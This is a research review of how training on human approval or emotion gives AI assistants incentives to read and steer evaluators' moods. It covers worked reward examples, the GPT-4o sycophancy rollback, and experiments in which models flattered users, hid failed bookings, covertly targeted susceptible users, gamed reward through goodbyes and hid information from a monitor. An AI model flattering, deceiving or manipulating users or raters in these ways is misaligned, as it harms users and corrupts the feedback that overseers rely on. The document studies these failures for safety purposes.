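A decision-maker has a control incentive on a variable when its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its reward (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*). An assistant might get a higher reward if its evaluator had slept well, but it has no control incentive on last night's sleep because no answer can change it. The evaluator's emotional state after the answer meets both conditions, since the answer can influence it and it can influence the evaluator's approval. Everitt and colleagues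 describe a similar case, in which a system that recommends posts may gain clicks by provoking strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks can be easier to predict.

A diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Their strength depends on how often people approve of each kind of behavior.

### What reading is worth

Suppose 70% of evaluators are calm and 30% are frustrated. The assistant can give an honest reply that points out a mistake in the evaluator's work, or a soothing one that plays the mistake down. The approval rates below are invented.

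| Reply | Calm evaluators | Frustrated evaluators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Soothing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A blind model, which receives no cue, has to treat all evaluators alike. It does best by always being honest, which earns an average reward of 0.65. A model that could read the evaluator's state perfectly would be honest with calm evaluators and soothe frustrated ones, earning an average of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77. The difference, 0.12, is the value of perfect information.

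Real cues are less reliable. If p is the probability that this evaluator is frustrated, given what the model has observed, an honest reply earns 0.8 − 0.5p on average and a soothing one earns 0.6 + 0.1p. The soothing reply earns more when p is above one third. Without a cue, p is 0.3, just below that threshold.

Now suppose the cue is right 70% of the time for both kinds of evaluator. It indicates frustration in 42% of cases, and half of those evaluators really are frustrated. Soothing everyone the cue marks as frustrated, instead of answering them honestly, raises the model's average reward from 0.65 to 0.692 but lowers the share of honest replies from 100% to 58%. Half of the evaluators it soothes are calm and would have been more likely to approve of the honest reply.

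Acting on a cue with accuracy q earns 0.51 + 0.26q. This exceeds 0.65 once q is above about 54%, barely better than a coin toss. The required accuracy is this low because 30% frustration is already close to the one-third threshold. If only 10% of evaluators were frustrated, the cue would have to be right about 82% of the time.

With these approval rates, a model would do better to ignore a single flag from the frustration detector described earlier, because only 28% of its flags were correct. Two flags in a row raised the probability of frustration to 58%, which is high enough that soothing the evaluator would increase the model's chance of approval.

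### What steering is worth

Suppose opening a session with flattery lowers the share of frustrated evaluators from 30% to 10%. If a blind model then answers honestly, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, up from 0.65. The extra 0.10 is reward gaming because the later answers, though still honest, are no better than before.

Training can reward steering an evaluator's emotions even when the model can't observe the evaluator. If sessions that open with flattery get more approval on average, training makes such openings more common. Hiding emotional cues from the model therefore removes the gain from reading them but not the gain from steering, because the model's answer still affects how the evaluator feels afterward, and that feeling still affects approval.

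Cues can still help a model choose whom to flatter. If flattery also irritated one calm evaluator in ten, flattering everybody would leave 17% frustrated and give a reward of 0.715. Flattering only the frustrated evaluators would still give 0.75. Otherwise, steering makes reading less useful. With only 10% of evaluators frustrated, perfect reading adds 0.04 to the reward, and the cue that is right 70% of the time is no longer worth using.

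*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats this problem more generally by giving each person a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they evaluate an AI system's actions, including emotions. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes these states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Correcting an error that annoyed someone also counts as influence under this definition, so it cannot distinguish good work from flattery.

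Carroll and colleagues also point out that evaluators in standard RLHF judge an answer after it has affected them. The assistant benefits from anything that makes them more approving by then, even if they would have objected to it beforehand.

### Training often looks only one turn ahead

In much of RLHF, the model writes one reply to an existing conversation and the reward model scores only that reply. According to *MUSIC* (2025), widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversations that differ only in the last turn. A model trained this way isn't rewarded for any later benefit of putting an evaluator in a good mood.

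Training that scores each turn separately would discourage slow steering. Suppose a flattering first turn loses 0.15 in approval, because it answers nothing, and then adds 0.10 to each later turn. The flattery raises total approval only in conversations of three turns or more, and a separate score for the first turn would reflect only the loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the point in *MONA*. If training optimises each step only for the reward at that step, the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them. They also tested this on a language model that reviewed loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The test data made nationality useful for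 the decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with step-by-step training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

The protection depends on how the approval is determined. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by running a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the result, the hidden signals returned. Something similar could happen if an evaluator scored an early reply only after the whole conversation, since the score would then reflect any mood the reply had helped create.

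The objection does not apply to reading an evaluator, which takes only one turn because the cue arrives before the reply and the score comes after it. Steering can also happen within one turn, because an evaluator may read a flattering first sentence before judging the rest. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent sycophancy in single replies and leaves an incentive to manipulate the person giving approval.

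A short horizon can even make some kinds of influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimises only the next click chooses clickbait, though it might not if it planned further ahead. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, similarly criticises preference labels from single sessions for putting too much weight on immediately repairing the user's feelings and keeping the conversation smooth.

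Training on longer conversations is also becoming more common in research. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains assistants on complete conversations with a simulated user. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a counselling model on up to four consecutive replies, with another language model writing the patient's messages. The model's score on a separate counselling benchmark first improved and then declined, while its reward kept rising. Training on single replies produced the same pattern and some of the same tricks, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Longer conversations therefore didn't prevent reward gaming, and they add delayed steering, which training on single replies leaves out.

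### Careful raters reward honesty

Reading the evaluator raises reward in the worked example only because frustrated evaluators prefer the soothing reply. Suppose better instructions lead them to approve of 60% of honest replies and 50% of soothing ones. Honest replies then do best with every evaluator, so a blind model and a perfect reader both score 0.74, and the cue doesn't help however accurate it is.

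Steering still increases reward, because frustrated evaluators score more harshly than calm ones. Lowering the share of frustrated evaluators to 10% would raise the reward for honest replies from 0.74 to 0.78. Careful raters who prefer honest replies in every mood therefore remove the incentive to read their mood, but they remove the incentive to steer it only if their mood doesn't affect their scores. Asking raters to compare two replies can help, because a good mood left over from earlier turns tends to favour both equally and so cancels out. The effect of flattery in only one of the replies may not cancel out.

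How much real feedback rewards honesty varies by prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored at least as well on the rest.

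They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreement had earned more reward, and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on which replies earn more reward. The prompts were text and conveyed a mistaken belief, so these results don't show how often a frustrated voice would make agreement earn more reward.

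Users of live assistants may give less careful feedback than paid raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share a misconception in the prompt. They did not test this. On a voice call, the user both makes the request and judges the answer.

Raters who value honesty can also fail to recognise it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF raised a model's performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, while its true performance fell by 1.8.

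Raters' moods could shift the reward too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) treats approval as an average over the states raters are in when they judge. Random moods cancel out in a large dataset, but a shift shared by many raters remains. Suppose raters under strain make 20% of the judgements and are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more validating of two equally good replies. An even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of the validating reply, and a reward model fitted to those judgements scores it about 0.12 higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with no direct evidence from people who rate language models.

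### Penalties hold the model near its starting point

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

If one reply earns Δr more reward than another, training multiplies the odds of the model choosing it over the other by exp(Δr / λ). The model shifts toward the reply with the higher reward, and the penalty affects only the size of that shift.

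The worked example assumes that the starting model soothes 5% of evaluators whatever the cue, and that the reward is the expected approval. With the cue that is right 70% of the time, soothing earns 0.10 more reward than honesty after a sign of frustration and about 0.11 less after a sign of calm. The table gives the resulting share of soothing replies.

| Penalty strength λ | After a sign of frustration | After a sign of calm |
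|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 89% | under 0.1% |

A weak penalty allows nearly all of the model's reading of the evaluator. A strong one almost eliminates it, but also limits what the model can learn from good feedback. *ARMOR* (2026) found experimentally that the penalties strong enough to keep training stable also prevented the exploration needed for further gains.

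The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the frequency of an unwanted behaviour in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model already does it. If the starting model never does it, the formula predicts that training won't introduce it.

Strong optimisation can select a reply that was initially rare, even if it is the least acceptable one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies, in which the least acceptable has the highest reward and starts with a probability of only 2%. Its reward is only 0.02 above that of the best reply, so λ, which is lower when optimisation is stronger, would have to fall below about 0.006 before this reply became the most likely of the three.

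*ARMOR* explains that the usual KL penalty punishes replies that the starting model was unlikely to write. A model can therefore narrow its behaviour to a few shortcuts with little penalty if the starting model already used them. Existing assistants often soothe people, so the penalty is a weaker safeguard against soothing than against rare behaviour.

Developers can also loosen the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Some recent methods for training on automatically checkable tasks omit it, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), though others keep it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from periodically resetting the reference model during RLHF than from weakening the penalty. After each reset, the penalty measures drift from a version that training has already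 changed. Penalties therefore limit how much a model reads and steers its evaluator, but they don't remove the incentive to do either.

### The cue has to be present in training

Reading an evaluator's emotional state increases reward only if the model receives the emotional cue during training and the reward for the same reply depends on that state. A text-only reward model doesn't meet the second condition. It doesn't receive the strained voice, so it can learn only the average approval for each reply, which is 0.65 for the honest one and 0.63 for the soothing one. Training against this reward model favours honesty with everyone, even if the assistant itself receives the audio.

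This is the strongest objection to the claim that training rewards reading the evaluator, and it holds for much of current practice. It fails in two cases. First, a developer might use a live evaluator's approval to reward a reply that the model gave after receiving audio or images of that evaluator. Second, the reward model might receive the recording along with the reply, and learn to score soothing replies higher after a sigh.

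Removing sound and video from training doesn't remove the incentive to steer evaluators. A reward model that reads the transcript can still learn that conversations with flattering openings get more approval, even without any information about who was frustrated.

It may not remove all the cues a model can read, either. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. Curt wording can be a proxy for a strained voice, and a model that learned to respond to one might later respond to the other, though this transfer is a conjecture. Text cues alone can be enough, since Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to identify and manipulate susceptible users even when these made up only 2% of the total.

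## Experiments that trained models on users' approval or emotions

In simulations, training on users' approval has taught language models to lie to users and encourage harmful plans. In commercial chatbots, it has produced flattery and other behaviour the developers did not want. Training on a simulated user's emotions greatly improves those emotions but sometimes worsens performance on the task. Almost all of this work used text, so it tests the incentive to please users but not the use of emotional cues from their voices or faces.

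### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns if a developer repeatedly trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users.

In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, who scored its replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The next round started with the updated model.

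The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to drink or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
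| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, and an early trial with a different training method had similar results.

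### Targeting a small minority

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value honest advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible. Before each conversation, the model received a written background with the user's age, job, history and character traits. The traits implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

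Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful plans when talking to those users and to behave properly with everyone else. This is a form of reading the evaluator, but the model relied on a description of a lasting trait rather than a sign of how the person felt at the time.

The team also tested whether the model needed such an obvious description. Half of the users in these tests were susceptible, and in one version they differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from favourite colours than from descriptions of gullible people, perhaps because its earlier safety training had made it more careful with people who seemed gullible.

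In another version, the two kinds of user had identical backgrounds and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The test with colours matters more for voice assistants because it shows that a model can exploit a cue with no natural connection to approval, as long as the two are correlated in training. The test with identical openings shows that ambiguous cues can also lead a model to mistreat people who would have preferred honesty.

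### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety-training examples into the training data. This had little effect, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores could have thought the problem was solved.

The benchmarks were poor at detecting harmful models, which often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the resulting model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. General benchmarks do not contain the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour. Written tests would probably also miss a model that behaved badly only when the user sounded tired.

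The team then had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this, although its instructions explained that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

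In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that were left.

When the team asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Training had not included written reasoning, so it changed these justifications without directly rewarding them.

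The simulation exaggerates some things. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad behaviour. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but this was unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful than training on one or two. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can adapt quickly to a user, but not that they learn to change a user's mood gradually.

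Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually than users, except for raters who talk to the model themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

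OpenAI's early assessment was that the extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can contribute to flattery in a real product, but because several things changed at once, it does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

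OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a small user trial went well and the company released it. The trial measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on these measures, so the trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not then include a test for it. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

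In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might not help if users stay satisfied with a chatbot because it agrees with them.

### Training on hearts at Meta

The Meta experiment with heart emojis had a cleaner comparison, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart. That weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

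| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise is only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because its calculation assumes the prompts are independent, although one person may have sent several.

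The goodbyes are a clear case of reward gaming. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations unnecessarily, and when a user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

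Training rewarded a cheerful tone. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply predicted to be more likely to receive a heart instead lists resources and reassures the user that tough times pass. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users' feelings matter most.

Rewarding hearts also conflicted with safety, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the data with a safety filter, but this hardly reduced the bias, so they relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

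The experiment shows that training on approval can change how a chatbot behaves towards its users in general. The published comparisons are averages over all users or over types of conversation, so they don't show whether the chatbot learned to treat people differently according to their mood.

A later Meta project was more cautious about using reactions as rewards. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the company's chatbots for social conversation. They found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They selected training examples using predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They think it is still an open question how to use such reactions well in reinforcement learning.

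The approach increased engagement in seven of eight live tests, but with version 12 the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot used far more emojis. A reward model trained on user conversations had scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning of overfitting. These checks can reveal that a model is exploiting one reward model's errors, but they would not detect flattery that both reward models score highly.

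### A simulated user's emotion as the reward

Some researchers use the user's emotion directly as the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to give emotional support. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user and received a personality, background, goal and hidden intention for each conversation.

After every reply, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel and updates its emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100. It then writes its next message. The conversation ends when the user reaches its emotional goal, the score falls to zero, or ten turns have passed. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

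The best version of the trained model averaged a final score of 79.2 on a test of supportive conversations, up from 13.3 and close to the 82.4 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. General abilities changed little. Accuracy went from 77.8% to 76.6% on a mathematics test and from 26.7% to 28.0% on a coding test.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a small model much better at raising a simulated user's emotion score. It does not show a model learning to steer users without being told to, because the instructions told the model to improve its "friend's" mood or bring the two of them closer.

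Wang and colleagues argue that these rewards are harder to game than an ordinary reward model. The simulated user has to explain each change in its score, and people can inspect that reasoning. Using a wide range of simulated users also makes it harder to exploit one set of tastes. The scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. The team also checked whether the model was raising its scores simply by writing longer replies, and found that the scores had risen before the replies grew longer.

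This last check is narrow. In Meta's experiment, reply length changed by only 2% between the baseline and the aggressive version, while the share of replies containing a goodbye nearly quadrupled.

The word "verifiable" in the method's full name, reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, is also too strong for these scores. A simulated feeling exists only in the simulator, so a program cannot check it against a fact as it can a mathematical answer. An inspector can check only whether the score follows from the simulator's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the main evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning what pleases DeepSeek-V3. The trained model scored 79.2 in that evaluation but 59.6 with more demanding and reserved simulated users. Some drop is expected because those users are harder to please, so the lower score does not prove that the model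 had gamed its reward.

The model also came to praise the user and express deep empathy much more often, while it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow problem-solving to genuine empathy, and they note that the advice it did give eventually began to improve the user's mood instead of lowering it. But the frequency of praise does not show how much of it was deserved.

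### Rewarding the user's next emotion

In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined an emotion reward with a practical task. Their system, LUSTER, helps users search a database and make bookings. At each turn, it labels the user's emotion from the text and selects a manner for its reply, such as compassionate or enthusiastic, which can influence that emotion.

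During training, LUSTER writes several possible replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The reward compares each score with those of the alternatives:

reward = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four replies score +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best reply's normalized score is about 1.4 and the worst's is about −1.4. If all four replies please the user equally, they have no effect on training. A bad mood from earlier in the conversation largely cancels out, as it does in comparisons between two answers.

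Feng and colleagues tested this reward alone and together with a reward for completing the user's task. They used two small language models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Sentiment in the table is the simulated user's average score per turn on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Training | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
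| No emotion features | 54.4% | 0.327 | 47.2% | 0.299 |
| Emotion labels, no reward | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, the emotion reward made simulated users happier but led to fewer completed tasks. Replies also left out or invented information more often, with the error rate rising from 1.50% to 2.19%. Feng and colleagues conclude that such a model can please the user even when its answer is incomplete or wrong. With Phi, the same reward increased both user sentiment and completed tasks. An emotion reward therefore doesn't always reduce task completion, and its effect may be hard to predict for a new model.

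Using both rewards led to the most completed tasks with each model. It also lost much of the gain in sentiment, which would be expected if some of that gain had come from pleasing users without helping them.

A small study with paid participants compared the final Llama system with the version without emotion features, using about 100 ratings of each. Self-reported feelings after the conversation averaged 4.22 out of 5 for the final system and 4.05 for the simpler one, but Feng and colleagues do not report this difference as statistically significant. Warm endings rose from 10.2% to 22.2%, which resembles the goodbyes in Meta's experiment. Unlike Meta's chatbot, LUSTER also asked more questions, and clarification rose from 53.1% to 72.7%. The participants did not try the version trained only on emotion, so it is unclear whether real people would have liked it despite its mistakes.

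### Less distress or less disclosure

Even an accurate measure of expressed emotion can be a poor measure of how well a conversation is helping someone. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied this with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning days later. In simulated conversations that began from real ones, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies per turn and used the one with the best predicted result.

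The team's best-balanced mixture of 26 behaviours increased predicted return visits, and choosing replies only for agreement with the user achieved 95% of that increase. This casts doubt on whether optimising for long-term satisfaction would reduce flattery, at least when satisfaction is measured by return visits.

When the chatbot chose replies to increase agreement and avoid disagreement, signs of distress fell by 1.8 percentage points, but users' messages became about three words shorter and showed slightly less insight. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in distress to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. The mixture of 26 behaviours increased positive feelings and appreciation but had no statistically significant effect on distress.

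Training on the same mixture had different effects from using it to choose replies. After reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users also agreed less often, although the mixture rewarded agreement. The company trained another version on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies and tested it with real users. It found improvements in both long-term return visits and the behaviours it considered therapeutic.

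Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, make a related objection to rewarding positive emotion. An automatic sentiment model scored a polite "Thank you" at 0.758, but scored a message committing to change while admitting it would be hard at only 0.583. Kim and colleagues instead rewarded their support chatbot when the user later expressed personal values it had been trying to encourage. This avoids rewarding mere politeness, though a chatbot could still learn to prompt users to state those values whether or not they hold them.

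### From text and simulation to live voices

None of these experiments trained a model on the live voice or face of the people who rated it. The chatbots that learned from listeners' facial expressions on video calls came closer, but their reward models took only text as input.

In the experiment with favourite colours, training linked an arbitrary cue with approval and changed the model's behaviour accordingly. The method doesn't require the cue to be in words, so the same learning process should carry over to multimodal assistants, where a strained voice that reached the model during training could serve as the cue.

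The simulation does not show how quickly a model would learn from real users. Its susceptible users had a fixed trait and gave feedback consistent with it. Real feelings change during a conversation, and current models detect the milder ones poorly. Real feedback is also scarce. If 0.1% of messages receive a heart and 2% of messages come from susceptible users who give hearts at the usual rate, a million messages would yield only about 20 hearts from them. A billion messages would yield about 20,000, so a large company might still have enough examples for a model to learn from.

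Results from emotion rewards are even harder to transfer to live systems, because a simulated user reports its emotion as an exact number that is correct by definition. A live system would have to estimate the emotion from a face or voice, and the model could learn to exploit mistakes in the estimate, for example by provoking polite smiles.

Real people may also tire of flattery over weeks of use, which the simulated users could not do. This could weaken the incentive to flatter in a product that people use every day. But users in OpenAI's small trial liked the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew days after its release, so a short experiment with live raters could miss the problem too.

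## Telling empathy, flattery and manipulation apart

An assistant that adjusts to its evaluator's feelings may be doing what a considerate person would do. Judging the fifth premise, that the behaviour is harmful, requires both a way to tell manipulation from empathy and tact, and evidence that emotional influence is strong enough to matter.

### What counts as manipulation

An empathetic reply shows understanding of how someone feels, whether or not the assistant feels anything. Tact changes the manner or timing of a message to spare someone's feelings but keeps its content. Flattery is praise that goes beyond what the speaker has grounds for. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026).

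Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review the main accounts in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The philosopher Robert Noggle sorts them into three kinds, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking them, or pressuring them. An influential account by Daniel Susser and colleagues defines it as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making.

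Each account has cases it handles poorly. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body appeal to emotion and may give smokers no new information, but few people would call them clearly manipulative. A person can also manipulate without lying, for example by mentioning recent plane crashes to keep a friend from flying.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition. They describe four features on which definitions differ:

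- **Incentive:** changing the person raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour looks like the result of planning how to influence the person. This implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

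Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion better than an incentive to influence does. A program that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what the student believes, but this does not make it manipulative, since the student may have asked for that change. According to Carroll and colleagues, a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and one who knows but does not agree is being coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the European ban on manipulative AI, describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that can fail in particular cases.

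Harm is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. People's moods change on their own, and whether a change was bad for someone is often a value judgment.

Researchers can test for intent by changing whether influencing the evaluator benefits the assistant and checking whether its behaviour changes too. For example, they could tell an assistant that no rating will follow and see whether it stops giving compliments. If the compliments continue, training on ratings may still have caused them, because a model can learn to compliment everyone without planning anything.

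### Social reward hacking

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, "social reward hacking", in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. An AI system does this when it uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, putting short-term reward ahead of the user's long-term psychological well-being. These cues come from the assistant and include praise and signs of affection. The short-term reward might be a good rating, a longer conversation or more personal information.

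Kirk and colleagues give excessive flattery, which training on approval can produce, as one example of social reward hacking. Another is using emotion to keep a relationship going, as when Replika's companion chatbots discouraged users from deleting the app. They don't require social reward hacking to be intentional. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is then no hostile third party to guard against.

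The definition of social reward hacking is narrower than that of reward gaming because it requires long-term harm to the person the assistant influences. If an assistant cheers up a tester before the rating form appears, the tester probably suffers no long-term harm, so this would not be social reward hacking. But the score would be too high, and a company might release a worse model because of it, which would harm later users. The fifth premise can therefore be true even when the evaluator is not harmed.

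### Four hard cases

One way to judge such behaviour is to ask whether the evaluator would still accept it if the assistant told them what it did and why. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for recommender systems, which could ask users afterwards whether they approve of a change. But a system that has changed someone's values may also have changed their answer. This is less of a problem with moods, since people can answer once the mood has passed.

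Slowing down for a confused user is clearly acceptable. The assistant could say openly that the user sounded unsure, and most users would be grateful. The user might give a higher rating, but it would reflect a clearer explanation. If the assistant guessed wrong, it could be patronising, but that would be a mistake rather than manipulation. The behaviour would stop being acceptable if the assistant simplified the explanation by leaving out a difficulty the user needed to know about.

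Delaying bad news until a rater has calmed down is harder to judge, because the assistant may be doing it to help the rater or to get a better score. Suppose an assistant finds a serious error in an angry rater's spreadsheet and finishes a smaller task before mentioning it. Many people would accept the delay if its purpose was to let the rater take in the news calmly, but few would if the assistant was waiting for the rater to submit the score. The assistant has to report the error before the rater submits the score or makes any decision that the error could affect. If the rater is about to send the spreadsheet to a client, even a well-meant delay does harm.

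An assistant fails the test if it tells a joke to cheer a tester up just before the rating form appears. The joke doesn't improve the earlier work, and a tester who learned why the assistant told it then would probably want to revise the score. Researchers could check for this behaviour by moving the form to different points in the session and seeing whether the jokes move with it.

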